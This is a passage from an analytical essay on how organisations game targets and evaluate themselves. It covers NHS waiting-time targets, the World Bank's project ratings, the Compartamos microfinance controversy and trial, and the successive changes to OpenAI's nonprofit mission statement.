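| Patients should spend no more than four hours in A&E | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April–June 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they could meet the limit |
| Ambulances should reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but by the end of 2002–03 the worst was near 70% | A third of services had "corrected" response times, and some records showed a suspicious spike at eight minutes |
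| Nobody should wait more than 12 months for planned admission to hospital | By March 2003 almost nobody in England did | Spot checks of waiting lists found errors at 19 of 41 trusts and deliberate misreporting at three |

The most serious harm was in areas the targets did not cover. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which the target did not count. Staff recorded that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. A trust could also have three stars while one of its clinical services was dreadful. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

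### The case for targets

The gains were still large. Long waits had been a chronic problem in the NHS for some 40 years. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings, and they did not match England's improvement. In March 2003, the share of people on waiting lists who had waited over a year was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. LSE, Bevan's university, has quoted the writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily".

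Patient surveys suggest that the improvement in A&E was real but smaller than the official figures implied. In 2002–03, 69% of patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours there. In 2004–05, 77% said so, when the official figure was 96%. Some patients may have misremembered how long they waited, but they had no target to meet and so no incentive to exaggerate the improvement.

Targets alone cannot explain the failures at Stafford, because every English hospital faced the same four-hour limit. An emergency department with enough nurses could meet it by treating people faster. Stafford had cut its staff, which left managers with fewer honest ways to comply.

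Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but close what they called the "audit hole", the lack of any systematic check on figures that trusts supplied about themselves. They recommended unpredictable inspections in person, and warned in 2006 that the Healthcare Commission's new methods were relying more on self-assessment and readily available data and less on site visits. When the Commission's investigators visited Stafford's A&E department in May 2008, they were concerned enough by what they found to call an urgent meeting with the chief executive.

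## The World Bank's grading of its own projects

The bodies that oversaw Stafford relied heavily on the trust's own declarations that it met the standards. The World Bank also asks staff to judge their own work, but a separate group of evaluators reviews the judgement on every finished project, and outsiders can read both the staff's judgement and the evaluators' review. If Aaron Wildavsky's doubts about self-evaluation are right, such an arrangement is likely to be rare and hard to keep up.

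### Why organisations avoid evaluating themselves

In "The Self-Evaluating Organization" (1972), Wildavsky argued that evaluation and organisation conflict. An evaluator must be ready to abandon a programme that does not achieve its objectives, and should sometimes conclude that the objectives were wrong. But the people around the programme need it to continue, because staff have jobs in it, managers have budgets to defend and clients rely on it. An organisation that took evaluation seriously would have to keep asking all of them to risk these things.

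An organisation could instead separate its evaluators from its administrators. Wildavsky thought this might leave people lower down to bear the burden of the changes that evaluators recommend. Staff who expect that have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. They also lose patience when findings arrive too late to help with their decisions. Wildavsky still favoured a little more evaluation over a little less, although in a 1979 version of the essay he said he had ended up wondering why organisations evaluate at all.

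For three decades people accepted or rejected this argument largely on its plausibility. *Towards the self evaluating organization* (Boyne, Gould-Williams and colleagues, 2004) then drew six variables from it and tested them statistically on public organisations. Together they explained 46% of the variation in self-evaluation. Organisations did more self-evaluation when leaders supported it and employees took part, and less when many of their sub-units were evaluating at the same time.

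This suggests that leaders can do something about the conflict Wildavsky described. But the World Bank already evaluates itself a great deal, so the more interesting questions are whether it does so honestly and whether it acts on the results.

### The approval culture

The World Bank is owned by its member governments and lends to developing countries. Its *Getting Results* (1993) describes the Bank's purpose as helping those countries to progress, so that "people now in poverty may live better and fuller lives". The Bank was then lending about $22 billion a year.

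In February 1992 the World Bank's new president, Lewis Preston, set up a task force on the quality of the Bank's projects, led by Willi Wapenhans, a vice president close to retirement. In his covering memo, held in the Bank's *Portfolio Management Task Force* archive folder, Wapenhans told Preston that the Bank's record was "measured in commitments and not in developmental achievements". A commitment is a loan the Bank has agreed to make.

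The task force blamed an "approval culture". GAO's *Status of World Bank Reforms* (1994), a briefing by the US Congress's auditors, reports that the Bank rewarded staff for getting new loans approved more than for managing existing ones. Staff therefore promoted loans to the Board when they should have been assessing them. They added features likely to win approval, even where these made a project too complicated to carry out. Multinational Monitor (1994), a magazine critical of the Bank, quotes the task force's finding of a "systematic and growing bias" towards optimistic forecasts of projects' returns.

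Staff divided their time according to the same priorities. Managers for East Asia told the task force that staff had once spent two-thirds of their time on a project after appraisal, the assessment that precedes a loan. Within a decade that share had fallen below half. A typical project received about four weeks of field supervision a year.

Meanwhile, the projects were doing worse.

| Who judged | Which projects | 1981 | 1991 |
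|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for the projects | In progress, with major problems | 11% | 20% |
| Operations Evaluation Department, the Bank's own evaluators | Completed, not satisfactory | 15% | 37% |

A summary posted by Global Policy Forum puts the failure rate for completed projects at 30.5% in 1989, so nearly a third of the rise came in the following two years.

The 20% and 37% figures cover different projects at different stages, and problems often appear late, so the difference between them does not only reflect how favourably staff viewed their own work. Among projects in their fourth or fifth year, staff reported major problems in about 30%, which removes more than half of the difference. Multinational Monitor also confused projects at different stages when it wrote that over a third of the Bank's $140 billion in projects was failing. The $140 billion was the value of loans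 still in progress, but the evaluators' figure was for finished projects.

The Bank had a reasonable defence. The 1980s were hard on its borrowers, and a study of 1,715 projects for the task force found that each percentage-point rise in international interest rates went with a two-point fall in the likelihood of success. A one-point fall in a borrower's growth rate went with a similar fall. The average economic return, where the Bank could measure it, was still 16%, well above its 10% minimum. Wapenhans himself saw "no cause for alarm". But the task force thought the Bank could do much better by changing its practices, and Preston agreed.

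The Bank also pointed to its AAA credit rating, which is a much weaker defence. Borrowing governments guarantee its loans and had repaid them consistently, so the Bank usually gets its money back whether or not a project helps anybody. A high volume of new lending is also poor evidence, because a government may want the money even if it doubts the project.

The evaluators' ratings, however, did show the decline, and they were produced inside the Bank, which counts against the strongest version of Wildavsky's argument. But the ratings had been falling for years before anyone acted on them. The Independent Evaluation Group's *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank* says that consultation on the report "opened the floodgates" for concerns that staff had long held but not openly acknowledged. It probably helped that the new president had asked for a frank account and that the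 report's author was near the end of his career and had little to lose.

Changing what the Bank rewarded was harder. Preston warned that executive directors and borrowers were as attached to lending as the staff were. In April 1993 the Board rejected management's first reform plan as too vague, and it later approved a second with 86 specific actions. The figures had already begun to recover slightly in the 1992 fiscal year, but the World Bank attributed this largely to managers restructuring, cancelling or closing poor projects. Cancelling a bad project can spare a country useless debt, but it raises the average without improving any other project.

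### How the Bank grades a project

The Operations Evaluation Department later became the Independent Evaluation Group, which now checks every completed project instead of a sample.

1. Before the Board approves a loan, staff write down the project's objectives and the indicators they will use to judge them.
2. While the project is running, staff file status reports, which include ratings and warning flags.
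3. When the loan closes, the project team writes a completion report, or hires a consultant to write it, and rates the outcome on a six-point scale from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. The team judges the project against its own objectives, including any formal amendments.
4. An evaluator from the Independent Evaluation Group reads the report, interviews the project's last team leader and gives a separate rating on the same criteria. This is a desk review, without a visit to the project. The Group completed 307 of them in the 2025 fiscal year.
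5. The Bank tracks and reports how often the evaluators downgrade a project. Staff call a significant difference between the two ratings a "disconnect".

The director-general of the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) reports to the Board, not to the managers whose projects the IEG reviews, according to the OECD's *World Bank Group Evaluation Profile* (2016). This makes the IEG more independent than NASA's safety offices were. But the IEG is still part of the World Bank Group, and the Board that receives its reports also approves the loans.

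The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) reports that evaluators' average rating for Bank projects rose from 3.8 out of 6 in 2013 to 4.3 in 2020 and stayed there until 2023. The evaluators attribute the levelling-off mainly to a growing share of projects in fragile and conflict-affected countries, where ratings are lower. Because the evaluators set these ratings themselves, generous marking by project teams cannot directly explain the rise. It could do so indirectly if teams had become better at writing reports that evaluators accept.

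### What staff learn, and what they leave out

The Independent Evaluation Group's *Behind the Mirror* (2016) examined the Bank's self-evaluation system through interviews with 110 managers and staff, along with workshops, surveys and a review of completion reports. The Group had helped to design the system, so it was partly judging itself. The study is more believable because the Group accepted some of the blame and reported complaints that its own reviewers were rigid.

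Half of those interviewed said they had learned from the system, for example by looking back over a project or coming to understand a client better. Most of this learning stayed with the people who wrote the reports. Other staff preferred to ask a colleague informally. In a survey of team leaders, 23% said they made substantial use of completion reports when preparing a new project, compared with about 50% for documents produced by clients.

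The reports themselves are part of the reason. The Group examined the lessons in 60 of them, an average of nearly six per report. Only 18% of the lessons had solid evidence behind them, and another 18% seemed to come "completely out of the blue". Many were too general to use, such as the observation that complex projects do badly where institutions are weak. Just 3% dealt with the Bank's own internal problems. Staff knew that rapid turnover of team leaders damaged projects, but they normally left this out of the reports, partly because the Bank publishes them. Templates for new projects may require a section on past lessons, and staff admitted that filling it in could be done just to comply, which is a small case of decoupling.

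Ratings made staff more guarded, because they feared the consequences of a bad one. They tended to treat a project's rating as a judgement of their own performance, although the Bank had not designed the ratings for that purpose. Some report authors ignored critical issues or chose evidence that would support the rating they wanted. One member of staff said team leaders worded reports carefully because an evaluator might take a line and "spin it".

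Managers also pressed authors to reduce disconnects, sometimes advising a team to rate a project lower than the team thought it deserved so that the evaluators would not downgrade it. Staff therefore had reasons to rate some projects too high and others too low.

Publishing the ratings may make staff less candid. At the International Finance Corporation, the part of the Bank Group that invests in private companies, ratings are confidential and staff worried less about bad ones. Yet interviewees described a lack of candour there too, so confidentiality alone would not solve the problem. Interviewees were much more positive about impact evaluations, which estimate what a project caused. Teams chose to do them because they wanted to know the answer.

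### Does the gap expose a bias or correct it?

A sceptic can say that the disconnect proves Wildavsky right, because people grade their own projects too kindly even when they know someone will check. Ratings were higher still where nobody checked them. In 2016 the Group noted that staff had rated 92% of the Bank's advisory and research products as satisfactory in achieving their objectives, without outside validation, and it considered some of these ratings unrealistic. The comparison with projects is loose, because an advisory paper may be easier to complete than an irrigation scheme.

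The Bank's defenders can reply that a bias does little harm once somebody has measured it. If evaluators regularly find that teams are too generous, the Board can use the evaluators' figures and discount the teams'. Few organisations allow outsiders to make this correction. The African, Asian and Inter-American development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development have adopted much the same combination of self-evaluation and validation, as the Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Comparative Analysis of Project Development Effectiveness Management Tools for Sovereign Guaranteed Operations* describes.

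The defenders' argument is good as far as it goes, but the published gap measures only part of the bias. Let *S* be the percentage of projects that staff call satisfactory, *R* the percentage that reviewers call satisfactory, and *T* the percentage that really are. Then:

*S* − *T* = (*S* − *R*) + (*R* − *T*)

The Bank can publish *S* − *R*, the gap between the team's ratings and the reviewers', but it does not know *R* − *T*, the error left after the review, because the reviewers work mainly from a report written by or for the team. In this invented example, 70 of 100 finished projects really are satisfactory, and each row describes a different way for staff to behave.

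| What staff do | *S* | *R* | Published gap | Error left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the evidence candidly but rate generously | 80 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Report candidly and rate doubtful projects low to avoid downgrades | 72 | 70 | 2 | 0 |
| Leave out unfavourable evidence | 80 | 78 | 2 | 8 |

A manager who wanted a smaller gap would be equally pleased with the last two rows, but in one the Board has an accurate picture, and in the other it believes that eight failed projects succeeded. *Behind the Mirror* found both kinds of behaviour in its interviews. A falling disconnect is therefore not good evidence that staff have become more honest, and a large one may mean that authors are still giving reviewers enough evidence to disagree with them.

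Inadequate evidence of results was a factor in 70% of downgrades, so a downgrade doesn't always mean that staff exaggerated. If a project improved children's health but nobody collected the figures, the reviewer may reasonably lower the rating. Part of the gap between staff's and reviewers' ratings thus reflects poor record-keeping. The Group's 2024 results report still found inadequate monitoring and evaluation in more than a third of the operations it rated.

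Evaluators could estimate how much error remains after review by visiting a random sample of finished projects, collecting their own evidence and comparing the result with the desk rating.

The review seems to make the Bank's average ratings more trustworthy than self-evaluation alone would, especially since staff know that someone will read their claims critically. It does less to correct what the Bank does next, since management does not have to follow the Independent Evaluation Group's recommendations. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* describes evaluators complaining that managers had failed to act on most of them. More recently, the Group reported swift progress on some recommendations from 2019 to 2023, but said that key areas still needed attention.

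### Were they the right projects?

Even a perfectly honest rating measures only how well a project met the objectives its designers chose. A project that sets out to build 200 classrooms can succeed by building them, whether or not the pupils learn to read. In its 2024 report, the Group warns that projects with modest aims may earn good ratings without evidence of any improvement in people's lives. In fragile countries, projects that aimed to expand access to services received significantly higher ratings than others. That aim may have been sensible where little else was feasible, and it may also have been easier to meet, but the average rating doesn't show whether either is true.

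Ratings can also easily miss harm that falls outside a project's objectives. *Behind the Mirror* found that the rating guidelines put too little emphasis on unintended consequences and on the views of the people a project was supposed to help. Of 156 projects that closed in the 2014 fiscal year and had clearly identifiable beneficiaries, 66 had surveyed those beneficiaries. In a random sample of 145 completion reports for projects whose safeguards required the borrower to consult citizens, only 12 reported on complaints. If a dam delivered the planned electricity but left displaced families poorer, their complaints might be the best evidence of that harm.

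A project's rating also doesn't show whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. A country can build a road on time and within budget when it needed clinics more. An external panel that reviewed the Group in 2015 observed that the Bank sometimes asked whether it was carrying out its work well, but seldom whether it had chosen the right work. The Group also reviews whole country programmes, which lets it look across many projects, but over ten years it found major inadequacies in the results frameworks of 83% of the programmes it reviewed. Without a clear statement of what a programme was for, it is hard to say whether other projects would have served the country better.

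The Bank has changed how it checks project outcomes more than it has changed the incentives for choosing projects. Thirty years after the Wapenhans report, the Independent Evaluation Group credited the Bank with better project design and high, improving ratings, but wrote that "staff careers are made on taking projects to the Board". The evaluators rate a project only after its loan has closed, often years later, and they interview the last team leader, who may not be the person who proposed the project.

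## Compartamos: from charity to listed bank

Through the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group also owned about a tenth of Compartamos, the Mexican microfinance lender at the centre of the best-known argument about mission drift. Compartamos makes very small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. In April 2007 its owners sold 30% of it on the stock market for about $450 million. Critics said that a charity for poor women had begun to profit from them. Compartamos's founders replied that it now reached ten times as many women as in 2000.

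### Who paid for it and who owned it

Compartamos means "let's share". According to NextBillion's *Compartamos*, the organisation began as a charity that gave away food and clothing, and its founder, José Ignacio Avalos, turned it into a lender in 1990. Women borrowed in groups and guaranteed one another's loans, so nobody had to pledge property.

CGAP (2007) gives the fullest account of the money. CGAP is a microfinance research body that had itself given the charity $2 million in 1996. Between 1990 and 2000 the charity received $4.3 million in grants and very cheap loans from development agencies and Mexican donors. By 2000 it had about 60,000 borrowers and wanted commercial funding so it could grow faster, so it and other investors set up a for-profit finance company to take over the lending. The company gained a banking licence in 2006 and ended that year with 616,000 borrowers.

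| Owner | Share before the sale | Received from the sale |
|---|---|---|
| The original charity | 39.2% | Over $100 million |
| ACCION, an American non-profit that supports microfinance | 18.1% | About $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation | 10.6% | $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private Mexican investors | 32.2% | Over $150 million |

These owners had paid about $6 million for all their shares between 1998 and 2000. The sale price implied a return of roughly 100% a year, compounded over eight years.

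CGAP concluded that the grants had not improperly enriched anyone. The donated money had bought shares that non-profits still held, and the charity planned to spend its proceeds on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. A shortage of other Mexican shares and the new banking licence had helped raise the shares' value at no cost to borrowers. But CGAP thought the largest part of the gain probably came from Compartamos's record of high profits, which it earned by charging poor women more than it needed to cover its costs.

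In 2005 its income came to about 88% of the money it had out on loan, almost all of it interest.

| Where the income went | Share of outstanding loans |
|---|---|
| Staff, branches and other running costs | 36.4% |
| Cost of the money it borrowed | 13.6% |
| Provision for bad loans | 3.4% |
| Taxes | 11.3% |
| Profit | 23.6% |

Borrowers also paid value added tax, which raised their rate above 100% a year. The median microfinance lender worldwide had an interest yield of about 31%, but Compartamos had higher costs for each dollar lent, because a $100 loan takes nearly as much staff time as a $1,000 loan and its loans were unusually small for a country with Mexico's wages. CGAP estimated that the company could have cut its yield from 86% to 68% if it had accepted the 15% return on equity normal for Mexican banks. By that estimate, most of the interest covered costs and about a fifth was extra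 profit.

When inflation surged in 1995, Compartamos raised its annual interest rate above 100% to cover its costs. When inflation later fell, the managers discussed bringing the rate back down. They had little direct competition and decided to keep it, so that profits could pay for expansion.

### Whom the bank had to please

Resource dependence is an organisation's tendency to meet the demands of whoever supplies its essential resources. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed the idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their account, a supplier's power depends on how badly the organisation needs the resource, how freely the supplier can withhold it and how easily the organisation could get it elsewhere.

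On this theory, a lender that replaces donors with shareholders gradually comes to care about what shareholders want. The buyers in 2007 paid about 27 times the bank's annual earnings, and CGAP warned that, because they had paid so much, they would have little patience with any interest rate that did not maximise profit.

The years before the sale fit the theory less well, because Compartamos had other sources of money and, to a considerable extent, chose which ones to depend on. Publicly owned and socially motivated funds were competing to invest in the best microfinance lenders, and CGAP was almost certain that Compartamos had turned some of them away. Its debts were only 1.35 times its equity, so it probably could have borrowed more. Compartamos preferred purely commercial shareholders because it wanted Mexico's financial sector to take microfinance seriously as banking. Large social investors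 would also have diluted the original owners' control.

By the end of 2006, borrowers had supplied about 41% of the company's assets through the interest they paid, which it had kept as retained profits. They had provided roughly as much as all commercial sources but had no influence. A woman who refuses a loan of a few hundred dollars has none of the leverage of a fund manager who can threaten to move $10 million elsewhere. Someone on the board could have spoken for the borrowers. The charity, ACCION and the International Finance Corporation, which all had development aims, owned two-thirds of the shares, and CGAP asked why they had not insisted on giving clients' interests more weight.

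### Yunus and the founders

Muhammad Yunus won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006 for his work at Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which had made small group loans famous. He saw Compartamos as the kind of moneylender he had founded Grameen to replace. "Their priorities are screwed up," he said in an interview in NextBillion's *Online Extra* (2007). The Center for Global Development quotes his view that nothing but a wish to make money could justify charging 100% interest. He thought profiting from poor borrowers showed that the lender had abandoned the purpose of lending to them.

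According to MicroCapital, Yunus classed a lender as profit-seeking if it charged more than 15 percentage points above its own cost of funds. For Compartamos in 2005, that limit would have been around 29%. Its running costs alone were 36.4%, so it would have failed the test even if it had made no profit. The Center for Global Development points out that skilled staff cost more in Latin America than in South Asia. Yunus's limit may suit Bangladesh, but in Mexico it is a poor way to tell whether a lender charges high rates out of greed or to cover high costs. His objection is stronger when applied to the profit, which the owners could have reduced.

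Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, who co-founded and ran Compartamos, argued that donors would never have enough money to reach everyone who wanted a loan, while investors would keep supplying it as long as they earned a return. "It's marvelous to have one creditor but it's marvelous to have one million creditors," Labarthe said in NextBillion's *Microfinance's Success Sets Off a Debate in Mexico*. According to the Star Tribune, the company said that its mission had not changed and that profit let it help more people sooner. In *A Letter to Our Peers* (2008), Danel and Labarthe called the debate healthy and argued that social and economic goals could reinforce each other. But they acknowledged, in a passage quoted in NextBillion's *Mexican microfinance institution Compartamos breaks silence on IPO* (2008), that nobody had agreed on how much profit was appropriate.

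Compartamos's number of borrowers rose by an average of 24% a year from 1996 to 2000 and by 46% a year from 2000 to 2006. The share sale cannot have paid for any of this growth, because the existing owners sold their own shares and the bank received nothing. The founders' case must therefore depend on the decision to become a company in 2000, and on the hope that a spectacular sale would draw investors to other lenders.

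Jonathan Lewis, who ran a non-profit that financed microloans, doubted that hope. In *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* (2007), he asked why today's borrower should pay too much so that tomorrow's borrower could have the same opportunity. CGAP's partial answer was that overcharging some women to reach others was defensible while Compartamos was a charity, because all the surplus was used to serve poor Mexicans. After 2000, part of the surplus belonged to private owners, so the same policy transferred money from clients to those owners.

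Compartamos was open about its change of form. CGAP says the funders expected from the start that a for-profit company would eventually take over the lending. They did not settle how much of the gain the owners could keep. The same question arose later when OpenAI's charity put its work into a company. CGAP's own grant set no conditions on future interest rates or profits, and CGAP admits it had never given much thought to the possibility that they would be so high.

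### Loan size as a measure of drift

Researchers who study mission drift in microfinance usually look at average loan size. Poor people tend to borrow small sums, so a lender whose average loan grows may be shifting from poor customers to richer ones, who bring in more interest for the same paperwork. The average is also easy to calculate, because every lender knows how much it has lent and to how many people.

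Compartamos's average outstanding loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006. This increase alone doesn't prove mission drift, because very different changes could have produced it.

| What the lender does (invented example) | Poor clients | Better-off clients | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the same women borrow $440 each | 100 | 0 | $440 |
| Keeps them at $127 and adds 100 women who borrow $753 each | 100 | 100 | $440 |
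| Replaces half of them with women who borrow $753 each | 50 | 50 | $440 |

The lender has dropped clients only in the last row. CGAP thought the first row explained much of the rise in average loan size at Compartamos. The company had kept its limit on first loans lower than it needed to, and when it offered a choice of sizes, nearly all its clients immediately took the largest. Loans also grow as groups repay and qualify for more, so a lender's average loan size will rise if it keeps its clients for years. CGAP suggested checking whether new branches were opening in wealthier neighbourhoods. A yearly survey of new clients' incomes would be better.

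Two studies used loan size to look for drift across the industry. In *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), Robert Cull, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch examined 124 institutions in 49 countries. Among institutions that lent to individuals, those that covered their own costs tended to make smaller loans and lend more to women, the opposite of what critics of profit would expect. But bigger institutions made larger loans and lent less to women. Cull and his colleagues said this was consistent with drift but not proof of it, because a difference between large and small lenders does not show that any lender began serving different clients as it grew.

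Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm's *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) came closer to observing change, using data spanning 11 years on lenders in many countries that had been rated by specialist agencies. The average loan had not grown in the industry as a whole, and lenders had not moved towards individual loans or city customers. However, higher average profit and higher average costs each tended to go with larger loans. An inefficient charity might therefore drift for the same reason as a greedy company, because larger loans are the easiest way to cover the cost of each client.

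Both studies suggest that growth, profit and high costs raise the risk of drift towards richer customers, but that commercial lending does not make it inevitable. They cannot settle the argument about Compartamos, because loan size is at best a rough sign of who borrows. If the bank had doubled its profit margin while lending the same sums to the same women, its average loan would not have changed.

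### Why repayment could not settle it

The argument also assumed that the loans had an important effect, good or bad, on the women who took them, but in 2007 nobody knew whether they did. CGAP acknowledged that Compartamos, like most microfinance lenders, had not rigorously compared borrowers with non-borrowers. It inferred that clients were benefiting from the fact that they came in large numbers and repaid on time. The World Bank's *Muhammad Yunus challenges Compartamos bank* adds that 88% of them came back for another loan.

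These figures suggest that the loans did not ruin a large share of borrowers, since defaults would eventually have risen if they had. But they are a poor measure of whether an ordinary borrower was better off, because she had strong reasons to repay either way. The other members of her group had guaranteed her debt and would usually cover a missed instalment, because if the group fell behind, none of them could borrow again until it caught up. The bank also reported each woman's record to the national credit bureau. A woman who sold her television or borrowed from a cousin to make a payment appeared in the bank's books as a success. About 10% of groups were at least 90 days late at some stage, yet only about 1% of loans ended in default.

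Growth in the number of borrowers has the same weakness. CGAP itself noted that demand does not prove benefit, and gave cigarettes as an example. Even a survey showing that clients' businesses had grown would have been hard to interpret, because women who seek loans may be more ambitious than their neighbours, or the local economy may have improved. Finding out what the loans did required comparing similar women with and without access to them.

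### The trial

Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Microcredit Impacts*, made that comparison when Compartamos entered north-central Sonora, near the border with Arizona, where it had never lent before. In March 2009 they divided the region into 250 neighbourhoods and towns and chose half at random. Compartamos promoted its loans door to door in the chosen areas and checked applicants' addresses to keep people in the other areas from borrowing. Violence later made 12 areas too dangerous to survey, which left 238.

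Between November 2011 and March 2012, surveyors interviewed 16,560 women aged 18 to 60 about their households and businesses. Each woman had a business, wanted to start one or would consider a loan. Women in the chosen areas had had access to the loans for an average of 27 months. Compartamos helped pay for the research, but the researchers kept control of the surveys and the analysis, and the interviewing firm did not know about the experiment.

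Because the areas where Compartamos lent were chosen at random, the two groups of areas should otherwise have been alike. Angelucci and colleagues compared them on 37 outcomes and found statistically significant differences in 12. The table gives some of the main results, along with informal borrowing, which they counted separately.

| Outcome | Average in comparison areas | Difference where Compartamos lent | Statistically significant? |
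|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, last two weeks | 450 pesos | +121 | Yes |
| Business spending, last two weeks | 327 pesos | +119 | Yes |
| Business profit, last two weeks | 145 pesos | 0 | No |
| Household income from jobs, last month | 4,541 pesos | −30 | No |
| Has a business | 24.3% | −0.4 points | No |
| Sold an asset to help repay a loan | 4.9% | −1.0 points | Yes |
| Household decisions she has a say in, out of four | 2.74 | +0.08 | Yes |
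| Borrowed from an informal source | 5.1% | +1.1 points | Yes |

Existing businesses grew, but their owners spent more to run them and made no more profit on average. The loans did not lead more women to start businesses, and household income did not measurably change. Women in the lending areas scored slightly better on a depression scale, trusted other people a little more and spent about 6% less on cigarettes, sweets and soda. They also bought fewer assets such as furniture, perhaps because repayments left them less to spend or because they no longer had to sell things and replace them later.

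None of this looks like an escape from poverty or a debt trap. Some borrowers may have turned to informal lenders to repay Compartamos, but fewer households sold belongings to pay a debt, which suggests the loans were not generally driving people into distress.

The averages include many women who never borrowed, so they understate what happened to those who did. Compartamos lent to 18.9% of the women surveyed in the chosen areas and, because some got round the address check, to 5.8% in the others. If the loans affected only borrowers, the effect on a borrower is the difference between areas divided by the difference in borrowing:

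effect per borrower ≈ difference between areas ÷ (0.189 − 0.058)

This multiplies every result and its uncertainty by about 7.6. The 95% range for profit widens from about 76 pesos either side of zero to roughly 580 pesos either side a fortnight, or nearly $50. That is close to the average business owner's profit in the comparison areas, so the trial cannot rule out a fairly large average gain or loss in profit. Considering all the outcomes together, Angelucci and colleagues conclude only that the data cast doubt on large, transformative effects in either direction.

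An average near zero could also hide large gains for some women and losses for others. The researchers found little sign that the worst results were worse in the lending areas. One exception was food spending, where the households that spent least spent even less in the lending areas than elsewhere. This is a reason to be careful about telling any particular borrower that the loan is harmless.

The trial also measured the effect of adding one more lender where credit was already available, since 54% of households in the comparison areas had borrowed from somebody in the previous two years. The first rural clients of the 1990s may have had fewer alternatives and gained more. But trials of microcredit in other countries were producing similar results, so the Sonora findings were probably not unusual.

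The findings make the founders' success in reaching more borrowers less impressive than it seemed. Lending to ten times as many women does ten times as much good only if each loan does some good, and the trial detected only a modest average benefit. It also found little to support critics' claim that the loans impoverished borrowers.

The trial did not test Yunus's complaint about the price. It compared areas of Sonora where women could get loans from Compartamos, at about 110% a year, with areas where they mostly could not. It did not offer anyone the same loan at 70%. A woman who paid less interest would have kept the difference, even if the loan did nothing for her business.

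## OpenAI: from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, moved a charity's work into a company that outsiders could invest in, as Compartamos had done. Its founders set it up in 2015 as an American non-profit. Since October 2025 its business has belonged to a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI has rewritten its mission several times, whereas Compartamos maintained that its mission had stayed the same. Outsiders can follow OpenAI's changes because US charities describe their mission to the tax authority every year.

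### What the founders promised

The founders filed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Under the certificate, OpenAI would support AI research for the public's benefit and not for anyone's private gain, and would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

OpenAI was firmer in its application for tax exemption, writing that it planned no "role in developing commercial products or equipment" and no joint ventures with for-profit firms, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The Columbian's version of the same Associated Press report adds that OpenAI called sharing its research with the public "central to the mission".

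OpenAI's first annual return, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016, gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the good of all humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI also wanted to help the world build safe AI, to spread the benefits widely and evenly, and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The statement puts benefit to humanity first and openness last, and freedom from financial return reads as a condition on how OpenAI would pursue that benefit.

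### Nine returns, six mission statements

| Return for | Promise to share openly | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Wording on safety | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Yes | Yes | "help the world build safe AI technology" | |
| 2018, 2019 | No | Yes | Same | |
| 2020 | No | Yes | Same | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | No | Yes | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | The mission is now to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" |
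| 2022, 2023 | No | Yes | Adds that the AI "safely benefits humanity" | |
| 2024 | No | No | None | One sentence: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Willison (2026) compared all nine returns in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found the same sequence. Press accounts are less reliable. Gioino (2026) counts six changes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, but the statement had six versions, so it changed five times. She also writes that every earlier return contained the word "safely". Only two of the eight did, although all mentioned safe AI technology.

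The dates on which OpenAI signed its tax returns matter as much as the years they cover, because it signed the returns for 2018 and 2024 after its structure had already changed. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the 2018 return, shows that OpenAI signed it in November 2019, eight months after creating a company for investors. The promise of openness no longer appeared in that return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the company became a public benefit corporation.

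OpenAI had, however, warned publicly that it would publish less. Its Charter of April 2018, a short statement of principles, cited safety and security concerns. This change of purpose was open, and the reason was respectable, since a powerful model can be dangerous if misused. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, this time citing competition as well as safety. Its return for that year nevertheless lists the GPT-4 report among its widely influential publications.

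The phrase about financial return lasted longest and was the least accurate. It was still in the tax return that Altman signed on 13 November 2024. A few weeks earlier OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion, which, as Gioino explains, would turn into debt unless the company restructured to remove the cap on investors' profits. By then OpenAI was plainly constrained by a need to generate a financial return, so deleting the phrase a year later made the mission statement more accurate.

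An earlier deletion attracted less notice. In its tax return for 2022, OpenAI said that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, with "uncompromised principles of safety" and "unencumbered by profit incentives". In its return for 2023, OpenAI still mentioned the legal duty but left out both phrases.

The loss of "safely" is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had used almost the same words as the 2024 sentence in its Charter since 2018. The same return still refers elsewhere to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and describes a new safety committee. These facts don't refute a more modest point made by Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change. He argues that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety if neither organisation's mission mentions it.

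### The charity and its company

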